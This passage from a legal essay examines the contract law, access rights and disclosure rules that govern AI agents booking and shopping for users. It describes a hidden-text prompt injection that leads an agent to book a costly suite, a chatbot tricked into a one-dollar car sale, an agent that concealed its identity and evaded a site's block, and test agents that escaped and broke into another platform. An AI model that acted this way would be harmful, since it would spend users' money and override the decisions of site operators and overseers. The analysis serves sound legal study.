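If Ana had booked it herself, the hotel would have a strong case, because she would have known the price was wrong. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), the same Singapore court refused to enforce orders for 1,606 laser printers that a website had listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the six buyers knew about the mistake.

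When the agent makes the booking, the hotel gets past the first obstacle in *Quoine*, because its mistake concerns the price itself, but it then runs into the second. Ana told the agent to stay under 600 euros, and nobody designed it to look for typing errors, so she probably keeps the room under the majority's test. Any reasonable traveller would see the error at once, so under Mance's test she probably loses the room unless she has already bought a non-refundable flight because of the booking.

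Article 8 is hard to apply to this case. It covers unexpected actions by automated systems, but not errors that people make when entering data into them. An employee's typo may therefore not be covered, but a price of 6 euros produced by the hotel's pricing software would be. The hotel would then have to show that Ana should have known. It isn't clear whether the test is what a reasonable person would have known if they had seen the price, or if they had been asleep, as Ana was.

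There is a case for making the hotel honour the booking, as it could easily set its system to reject any price below 50 euros. But AI agents make such errors far more expensive. A few people might once have noticed a six-euro room before the hotel corrected the price, whereas thousands of agents comparing prices all night could fill the hotel in minutes. A fair compromise would let the hotel cancel a booking made at an obviously wrong price if it acts promptly, but make it pay Ana's reasonable expenses in the meantime. If the price were 420 euros, the hotel should have to honour it, since the room could be on sale.

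### An agent tricked by a web page

Suppose Ana's agent reads a page containing a message to AI agents, written in white on a white background so that Ana would never see it. According to the message, the user has already approved the deluxe suite at 1,400 euros. The agent believes this and books the suite.

If the hotel planted the text, Ana should be able to escape the booking under almost any approach. The hotel has deceived her through her software, and it can't claim it believed she wanted the suite. Article 8 also covers this case, because the guide counts third-party interference as a cause of unexpected actions, and the hotel knew that Ana didn't expect the booking.

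Users can also trick a company's agent. In 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call this a legally binding offer. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and no court had to rule on the matter. A buyer who tricks a chatbot into making such an offer could hardly claim to have relied on it in good faith.

The case is harder when a third party deceives the agent. Someone might hide an instruction in a guest review on a comparison site, so that the agent books an innocent hotel at its normal price of 590 euros. The majority in *Quoine* discussed almost the same situation. If B tells A something false, and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who knew nothing about the lie, the contract between A and C stands. Article 8 leads to the same result, because nothing about the booking would alert the hotel to the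 deception.

Ana would then have to pay for the room and seek compensation from the trickster or the travel company. That is unlucky for her, but the hotel was even less able to prevent the trick. The loss should ideally end up with the company that built or deployed the agent, because it was best placed to make the agent resist hidden instructions.

### Promises made by a company's chatbot

Companies, too, have tried to deny responsibility for what their software told customers. After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page containing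 that policy.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline, which had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

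The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt reasonably relied. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a new contract, so the legal basis was narrower than people often suggest when they cite the case as proof that a chatbot's promises bind the company. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

A Chinese court later declined to enforce a more extravagant promise. In a case reported in January 2026, a general-purpose chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it turned out to be wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a legally effective promise in its own name, and that this promise did not express the company's intention either.

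The two rulings can be reconciled by looking at what the user could reasonably assume. An airline's customer can reasonably assume that the airline's chatbot knows its refund policy. Hardly anyone would assume that a software company had decided to offer a stranger 100,000 yuan over a question about a campus. Similarly, if the Lisbon hotel's agent tells Ana that breakfast is included, the hotel should have to provide it, but it should not have to give her the hotel itself if the agent promises her that.

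### Consumer purchases in Europe

UNCITRAL designed its rules for trade. Consumer contracts raise extra problems because much consumer protection law assumes that the consumer reads the screen. In 2025 the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts, which legislators are free to adopt or ignore. Broadly, the rules attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it and keep ordinary consumer protection in force for the contracts it makes. They also aim to give consumers control over the assistant and to protect it from manipulation by traders.

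The project has since moved on to contracts between companies. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that the institute has not yet approved. Ready-made terms could matter a good deal, since the UNCITRAL law lets the parties agree to override its rules on attribution and unexpected actions.

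Existing EU law shows why the consumer rules are needed. An online trader must make sure the consumer expressly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a clearly worded button. Otherwise, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a hotel reservation made through Booking.com and held that only the words on the button count. When Ana's agent clicks the button, attribution makes that click her acknowledgement, even though she has read nothing. The button's warning protects her only if the app passes it on to her before the agent pays.

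Since June 2026, EU traders have also had to provide an online withdrawal function wherever consumers have a legal right to withdraw from a contract made through a website or app. This could help with purchases an agent made by mistake, including the loyalty scheme Ana never asked for. It won't help with the room, because the right to withdraw doesn't cover accommodation booked for specific dates. In the UK, the CMA's guidance covers the hotel's agent but doesn't settle when Ana is bound by her own agent's mistakes.

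## Whether a website or service may turn an agent away

Suppose Ana has an account with a booking site, where she can search for rooms, compare prices and pay with a stored card. The site's terms forbid automated access, so it blocks her AI agent when she sends it to do the same things. Ana thinks she may use her account however she finds convenient, but the site's owner thinks it agreed to serve Ana, not a program run by a company it has never dealt with.

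Terms like these are common. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies that restrict automated access, with clauses such as "no bots" or "no credential sharing". The law behind such bans grew out of disputes over scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are now in court over an agent that shops for one customer at a time.

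### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the appeal court's opinion by Judge Milan Smith, describes how the Assistant shops. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon's servers.

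Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Doing so would have let Amazon block the Assistant. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours.

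Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that Perplexity's trespass was unlawful even if it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had called the case close, granted a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out of the store while the lawsuit continued. She found that the Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’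 to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' permission made no difference to this finding. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction about a week later.

On August 4 the court threw out the injunction. It didn't decide whose permission counts, because it thought Amazon would probably fail at an earlier step. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool. The court held that the user had entered Amazon's computers with that tool. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, which didn't amount to entering them.

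Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks and caused promotional messages to go to its users' friends inside Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held it liable for continuing after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had agreed to share the promotion. This looks a lot like Perplexity's conduct. Smith replied that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on authorization. That court's description also implied that Power had reached Facebook's servers.

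The court added that ambiguous criminal laws should be read in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had hacked Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress wanted to criminalise shopping with an unusual browser.

Treating software as an instrument worked against Ana when her agent overspent, because she couldn't argue that it lacked authority. Here the same view helps her, because if the visit to the site is hers, the agent doesn't need a separate right to be there.

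### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove one element of its claim on the existing record. Smith stressed that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The answer could change if Perplexity turned out to have more control over the Assistant. The court didn't consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

The ruling also depends on how the agent connects to the site, which users seldom know. If Ana's agent runs on the travel company's servers, and those servers contact the booking site directly, the company will find it harder to argue that only Ana gained entry, even though the agent would look the same to her.

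In a footnote, Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A site that can't use hacking law against the developer may therefore act against the customer instead, for instance by closing Ana's account. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. Targeting customers seems a worse way to settle the matter, because Ana has far less power to resist than Perplexity does.

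Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends on where the software ran and what it did, so new facts about the servers could matter a great deal.

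Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Muse users see a message saying that an unauthorized agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

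Pattison and colleagues, who wrote shortly before the August ruling, think that the public should settle these disputes openly instead of leaving them to laws made for scrapers. They propose three principles:

- Delegation. People who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking that agent.
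- Transparency. Services should disclose which agents they allow, which they block, and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people who authorized them. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody authorized it.
- Proportional restriction. A service may restrict agents only to deal with concrete risks, and only as far as it needs to. The evidence can come from past incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur.

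The first two principles depend on each other. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". But a site that bans agents will block any that identify themselves, so developers have little reason to be open unless sites must admit honest agents. And a site can't be expected to admit agents it can't tell apart from scrapers. By these standards, Perplexity was wrong to hide the Assistant, and Amazon would need a better reason for excluding it than not having agreed to participate.

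### Two refusals put to the test

To decide whether a restriction is proportional, Pattison and colleagues borrow a test from constitutional law, where courts use it to judge limits on people's rights. A restriction has to pass three steps:

1. It is suited to achieving its stated aim.
2. It is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs don't outweigh its benefits.

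Suppose a small online guide to Portuguese guesthouses has 10,000 visitors a day, who open 150,000 pages in total, or 15 each. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 500 visitors switch to agents that do, those agents will open 150,000 pages a day and nearly double the guide's total to 292,500. Suppose the guide bans agents in response.

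The ban passes the first step because it reduces the load. It probably fails the second, because the guide could instead cap each agent at 60 pages per visit, which would bring the total to 172,500, only 15% more than before. The cap also passes the third step, since its only effect on Ana is a somewhat shorter list of guesthouses. A complete ban might still be justified for a few hours while the site is failing, or for longer if the owner has no practical way to set a cap.

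A larger site might fail at the first step if it blames the wrong traffic. By one estimate from 2025, scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. At that ratio, blocking the users' agents would remove only about 3% of their combined traffic.

Now suppose the guide can handle the traffic but earns 10 cents in advertising from each visitor. Agents don't look at ads, so 500 of them cost it 50 euros a day. A ban helps only if the people behind the agents then visit the site themselves, and some will go to another guide. A fee of 10 cents per visit would replace the lost income and still let the agents in. If the guide can collect such a fee, the ban fails the second step. If it can't, the third step depends on how much it stands to lose. Fifty euros is 5% of its income, but if half its visitors used agents, it might have to close, and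 then agents couldn't use it either.

Pattison and colleagues might reject this second ban before reaching any of the steps. They suggest that preserving advertising revenue may not be a legitimate aim, since the law lets people use ad blockers. The comparison is not enough to show this, because a site may also refuse to serve visitors who block its ads, and many do. Elsewhere they accept restrictions based on cost if agents threaten to ruin independent publishers before other sources of income develop. That seems the better view, and it means lost advertising revenue must carry some weight. It should carry much less when a shop complains, because the shop still gets paid for whatever the agent buys.

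### Does the agent use only its user's entitlement?

The delegation principle assumes that an agent claims no right of its own. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking the relative would block the patient's authority. They also compare it to a browser, which a site shouldn't be able to choose for its visitors. The medical comparison fits best when users can't manage a site without help, for example because of a disability. It fits less well for Ana, who could do the searching herself but prefers not to.

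The assumption is weaker when an agent works on a scale no person could. Ana may look up the price of any hotel in Lisbon. Her agent could look up all of them every minute for a month, and she would be entitled to make each search. The site never set a limit because no person had the patience to search that much. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages, and the volunteers who review changes soon banned it. The volunteers can manage one such agent, but hundreds could overwhelm them. Pattison and colleagues accept that the ban was legitimate and that agents must keep within their users' limits. But many of those limits were never written down, so services will have to write new ones for agents.

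An agent can also expose other people's data to its developer. Ana may read her friends' messages in a group chat about the trip. But if her agent reads them by sending screenshots to its developer, as Comet's does, the company receives messages written by people who never dealt with it. Ana can consent to this for her own messages but not for theirs. Pattison and colleagues allow restrictions that protect other people's privacy, and they regard collecting training data as outside the agent's authority. However, the developer gets a copy of the messages even when the agent does exactly what Ana asked.

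In some settings, people are entitled to take part only as themselves, not through an agent. A member of an online support group for bereaved parents, for example, can't send an agent in her place, because the others came to talk to other parents who have lost a child. Pattison and colleagues would let such groups exclude agents, but they treat this as an exception that needs a concrete justification.

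Many services may lawfully refuse a human delegate too. A gym doesn't have to let Ana's brother use her membership, and a language school doesn't have to let him take her exam. Pattison and colleagues answer that services refuse human delegates to stop them from getting something they would otherwise pay for, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. This explains the gym's rule but not the school's. They also overlook the company behind the agent, which may earn subscriptions or commissions from the visit and may compete with the site. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it had a commercial reason, perhaps among others, to keep Perplexity's out.

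Pattison and colleagues say agency law supports the delegation principle. It does set useful limits on agents. For example, an agent that collects data for its developer exceeds its authority. But agency law mainly governs the consequences of dealing with an agent, and generally doesn't require anyone to deal with one. A right of access for agents would need another basis, most likely legislation.

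The assumption holds up well when an agent buys one item at roughly human speed from a shop open to everyone and handles only its user's data. It is a good reason for a presumption in favour of agents in such cases, but not for extending that presumption everywhere.

### The case for letting sites refuse

The simplest argument for the platforms is that they built their sites and should decide who uses them. American competition law mostly supports this view. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law. They add that it has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a site and its visitors. They also point out that platforms often present themselves as neutral forums to avoid liability for what users do there, and argue that a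 company that claims to be neutral shouldn't dictate how people reach its content. This last argument is fair against a marketplace or a social network but weak against a newspaper, which chooses everything it publishes and has never claimed to be a neutral forum.

Security is a better argument in principle, since hidden text on a page can trick an agent into buying things. Amazon made this argument but had little evidence for it. Smith noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

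Publishers have more to lose than shops. An agent may take the answer from an article without showing the reader its source, so the publisher loses recognition as well as advertising. Pattison and colleagues reply that chatbots already cause this problem and that AI companies should keep sources visible. They also point to publishers that have sold licences to AI companies, including for articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question. But publishers can sell these licences partly because they can refuse access. If every user's agent had a right to read free articles, AI companies would have less reason to pay for them. A right of access for agents should therefore come with a way for publishers to charge.

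### Senator Warner's bill

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill that Virginia senator Mark Warner released in June, would make much of this law. It would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Their users would have a right to appoint an AI agent to shop, post and manage settings for them "on the same terms as a user", and the platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents. An agent would get no more access than its user has.

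In return, companies offering agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Their agents couldn't benefit themselves at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising, and users couldn't waive these duties. An agent that took the commission from hotel A and cost Ana 50 euros would violate them, regardless of its terms of service.

A platform could exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud, whose provider hadn't registered, or whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set necessary security standards, but would have to report its reasons to the Commission and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem if it turned an agent away for failing them. The provider could appeal. Heavy traffic would justify limits and fees in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Lost advertising isn't on the list, and it is doubtful that a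 platform could count it as a cost of providing access. The size threshold makes this much less of a problem, because it exempts most publishers and certainly the guesthouse guide. But the draft has no exception for a support group hosted on a large social network.

Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as still pending there and expected it to change in committee. Also on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident in support of the bill, but the incident could also make legislators wary of requiring platforms to admit more agents.

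The law firm points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which is how Comet works. The bill is written for agents that connect through a separate channel, where the platform can check them and revoke their access. It also leaves open who pays when an agent that is allowed on the site misunderstands its user and buys the wrong thing.

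## What people are entitled to know about an agent

Suppose the owner of the small guesthouse gets an e-mail at ten in the evening, offering 480 euros for a double room. Ana's agent wrote it, but nothing in the e-mail shows this. People who call for "transparency" about agents could mean any of four things the owner doesn't know:

- Nature: whether the writer is a person or an AI.
- Principal: whose agent it is.
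- Authority: what it may agree to on that person's behalf.
- Conduct: what it has actually done.

A guesthouse owner who knows that an AI wrote an e-mail may stop worrying about offending anyone, and may not want to spend half an hour on a friendly reply to an AI that is also writing to eleven other guesthouses.

An owner who takes a booking from an agent needs to know who its principal is, because software can't pay for the room if nobody turns up. A hotel manager who keeps hearing from a bankrupt company's agent already suspects that it is a machine, so the only thing worth knowing is who it acts for.

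Just before accepting the booking, the owner needs to know whether the agent has the authority to make it, because that determines whether the booking will hold. But the owner only needs to know the part of that authority that applies to this deal, which is that the agent may pay 590 euros. Ana would rather the owner didn't learn that it may pay 600.

A record of what the agent did is mostly useful afterwards, and mostly to Ana, who wants to know why she is paying 590 euros when another hotel cost 540. A court may need the same record. The hotel's owner ordinarily has no claim to see it, but would have a good one if the agent had mentioned a rival offer of 450 euros that never existed.

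### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, mainly concerns disclosing that an agent is an AI. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider (roughly, its developer) must design it so that they learn, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect.

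The EU amended the Act in July. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not change the duty to inform people. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, and that date has now passed too. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

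In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines stating that AI agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Article 50 of the EU AI Act mentions only the first, and guidelines don't bind the courts, so a developer could contest the second.

Under the guidelines, the e-mail to the guesthouse should carry a clear label. A sentence in the app's terms wouldn't be enough, and neither would signing the e-mail "your booking assistant", which could describe a person. If the owner asks whether a person is writing, the agent has to tell the truth. An exception covers cases where it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but the European Commission limits this to situations with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding tool available only to professional developers. These duties fall on the developer. Ana has none of her own under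 the Act because she uses the agent privately.

The guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers two agents that agree on a price overnight if a manager reads the booking in the morning. A developer who can't predict whom an agent will meet should design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be interacting with a person, including a receptionist answering for a company.

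Article 50 also does little for a job applicant if the hotel's agent ranks her without communicating with her. Another article requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Recruitment is listed as a high-risk use, but the duties for such uses now start only on 2 December 2027.

DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that American states differ in which dealings their rules cover and in when and how a company must disclose. California's best-known law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, dates from 2019 and is much narrower than its reputation suggests. It prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to promote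 a sale or influence a vote. If Ana's agent passes for a person but makes an honest offer, it probably stays within this law.

Under the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), an online account counts as a bot only if it is automated and a person is behind none, or almost none, of what it does. If Ana writes most of the messages from her e-mail account and her agent writes the rest, the account isn't a bot under this definition.

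A later bill, *AB 410* (GovBuddy, 2025), would have dropped the requirement of deceit. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The bill stalled in a state Senate committee in August 2025.

California has since passed a more limited law, which the governor signed on 28 September (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). It forbids businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires a clear disclosure if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. Maine has had a similar rule, without the revenue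 threshold, since September 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

Twelve states have also passed laws on "companion" chatbots. Three of these laws are in effect and nine start in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). They have little to do with booking agents. Washington's, for example, excludes systems used only for customer service (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026).

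An older California rule on automatic telephone diallers comes closer to what the guesthouse owner needs. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a natural voice must first give the name, address and telephone number of the business behind the call, then ask whether the person consents to hear the recording.

| Rule | Nature | Principal | Authority | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
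| EU, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | Only in the guidelines | No | No |
| California, 2019 bot law | Only where the user intends to deceive | No | No | No |
| California, AB 1609 | Yes, for large businesses' chatbots that could mislead | No | No | No |
| Maine, 2025 | Yes, for businesses' chatbots that could mislead | No | No | No |
| California, automatic diallers | In effect, by asking to play a recording | Yes | No | No |

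The American chatbot laws can leave out the principal because they cover companies' own chatbots, and customers on an airline's website know whose chatbot they are using. When Ana's agent e-mails the owner, however, the owner may well guess that software wrote the message but can't tell who will pay. Agency law and contract law already give people reasons to ask about authority and to keep records, so the two empty columns on the right are less serious than they look. But neither body of law gives the owner a quick way to check.

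### How an agent can prove whom it works for

A label identifying an agent is easy to fake, so proof requires something that other people can't forge. Anyone can write "I am booking for Ana", and any browser can send whatever user-agent string its maker likes, which is how Perplexity's shopping agent went unidentified on Amazon.

The information people are entitled to includes an identifier for the agent itself. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user and history, and not just to the model. Millions of copies of a model may run at once, and a complaint about one user's agent shouldn't count against everyone else's. The ID can link to further information, such as who developed the system, whether anyone has certified it, and what incidents it has been involved in.

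An identifier doesn't show that Ana sent the agent. For that, Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), extend the standards behind the familiar buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. They rely on digital signatures. A signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key, which anyone can check with a matching public key and which no longer fits if someone alters the document. In Ana's case it could go like this:

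1. A company that already knows Ana, such as her e-mail provider, signs a token confirming who she is.
2. The agent gets a second token that identifies this particular instance.
3. Ana authorises a third, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when, for example "book one hotel room in Lisbon, before 10 November".
4. The agent presents the tokens to the hotel. Because someone could have copied them, the hotel sends a random number, and the agent signs it with a secret key that only it should hold.
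5. The hotel's software checks the signatures, makes sure that the delegation hasn't expired and Ana hasn't cancelled it, and compares the booking with the stated limits.

The exchange takes well under a second, and the hotel learns what the agent is, whom it acts for and what it is authorized to do. The exchange also gives Ana some protection against strangers who book in her name.

A valid token doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wants. An agent misled by hidden text on a web page still holds valid tokens, and the hotel's checks will catch the mistake only if it breaks one of the stated limits.

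Valid signatures also don't settle who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Suppose an intern at the Lisbon hotel issues a token that lets the hotel's agent sign a three-year laundry contract. Every signature is genuine, but the intern had no power to commit the hotel to anything.

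Their answer, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), adds an independent registry. The registry lists each AI system as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified people or companies. The people responsible attach terms to it, partly in ordinary legal language and partly in code. A component beside the agent, called the legal interlock, first checks that the agent is still the one registered under that identity. It then tests each act against the terms and allows it, denies it, refers it to a responsible person or forwards it to another control system. A clause can also require several parties' systems to approve an act before it happens. If the laundry contract also needed the finance director's approval, the intern's token would not be enough for the agent to proceed.

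Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. This would make the registry useful, because a hotel could refuse any agent without an entry, but also hard to avoid. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer would have to register it before it could book a room, and whoever controlled the registry could shut her out of much of the economy. The designers list the registry's governance, a formal account of possible attacks and empirical testing among their open questions. AULA is therefore better evidence of what signed tokens leave out than of how to supply it.

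The EU may achieve part of this with a simpler system. In its guidelines, the European Commission mentions that its digital identity wallets, which hold official credentials on a person's phone, could also store proof of an agent's identity and authorisations.

### Authorised but unnamed

If every agent has to prove whom it works for, people lose some of the anonymity they have now. Ana can call a guesthouse and ask whether the pool is heated without giving her name. A literal reading of the EU guidelines would require her agent to name her when it asks the same question. Losing that anonymity matters much more to someone whose agent is looking for a divorce lawyer, an HIV test or a women's refuge.

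The delegation principle suggests that an agent should have to reveal about as much as its user would, because it exercises its user's entitlement. Ana could read a public page without giving her name, so an agent reading it for her should only have to prove that somebody authorised it. Pattison and colleagues ask for more: they want agents to state their purpose and who authorised them. If the agent books a room that Ana will pay for on arrival, the guesthouse would normally want a name.

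In the difficult cases between these, the counterparty doesn't need a name today but may need one later. Car number plates deal with the same problem. Other drivers see the plate, a registry records the owner, and someone who wants the name after an accident has to give a reason. A registry like AULA's could work this way for agents. The registrar would hold Ana's name, the guesthouse would see that the agent acts for a registered person, and a court could order the registrar to reveal the name.

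The agent shouldn't show everyone the same number, though. If forty hotels see one identifier, they can compare notes, work out that the same customer has been looking at rooms every night for a week, and raise their prices. A different pseudonym for each hotel would prevent this and still let the registrar trace all forty to Ana. But the registrar could still misuse its list of who sent which agent where, and both thieves and governments would be interested in that list. There may be no registry safe enough for the woman looking for a refuge, and her agent should be able to ask general questions without any link to her.

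Human agents have long acted for people they don't name, for instance when they bid at auctions. Under the *Restatement*, an agent who makes a contract for a principal whom the other side can't identify is ordinarily a party to the contract too, unless the agent and the other side agree otherwise. A seller who doesn't know the buyer can therefore sue the agent. Software can't be a party to a contract, so the rule can't be applied to it unchanged, but the reason for the rule still holds. If the travel company wants to keep Ana's name from the guesthouse, it can pay with its own card and take responsibility for the booking. An agent could then leave its principal unnamed whenever a company with money took responsibility in the principal's place, or when the dealing was so minor that there was nothing to take responsibility for.

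### What disclosure does to trust, purchases and bargaining

Companies worry that people will end the conversation once they learn they are talking to a machine, and early experiments suggest this worry is justified. Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues, in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

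Telling people that they are dealing with a bot can also make them less cooperative. In a 2019 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They told some players the truth about whether their partner was a bot and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people believed the bots were human.

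These results date from a time when hardly anyone had talked to a capable AI. Newer studies find smaller effects in the same direction. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people were trusted less when they admitted using AI for their work. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. These experiments concerned people who used AI, not agents that identified themselves. The games that Dvorak and colleagues ran in the same year are closer to Ana's situation. Players in those games also treated the other side worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for it.

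Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot sold as well as good salespeople when customers did not know what it was, but that customers who knew considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their reaction looks like prejudice, but it does not show that disclosure harms customers. The study measured sales, not whether customers needed what they bought, and some of those who hung up may have been using the judgment that disclosure is meant to allow.

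The results show why voluntary disclosure won't become common. If Ana's agent identifies itself and other travellers' agents don't, she may get a worse price. A rule that binds every agent at least removes her disadvantage against other agents, though not against people who write their own e-mails. Luo and colleagues also found that the loss was smaller when the chatbot identified itself late in the conversation. Article 50 rules out that delay for EU customers, since the chatbot would already have influenced them by then. Companies tempted to say nothing also face a risk, because Schilke and Reimann found that people who used AI were trusted even less when someone else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves.

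### What developers make public

Labels and tokens give people information about one agent in one interaction. Someone deciding whether to use or admit a product also needs to know what its developer has tested and how the product behaves by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026 by Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues, compiles this information for 30 prominent agents from public documents and correspondence with the developers.

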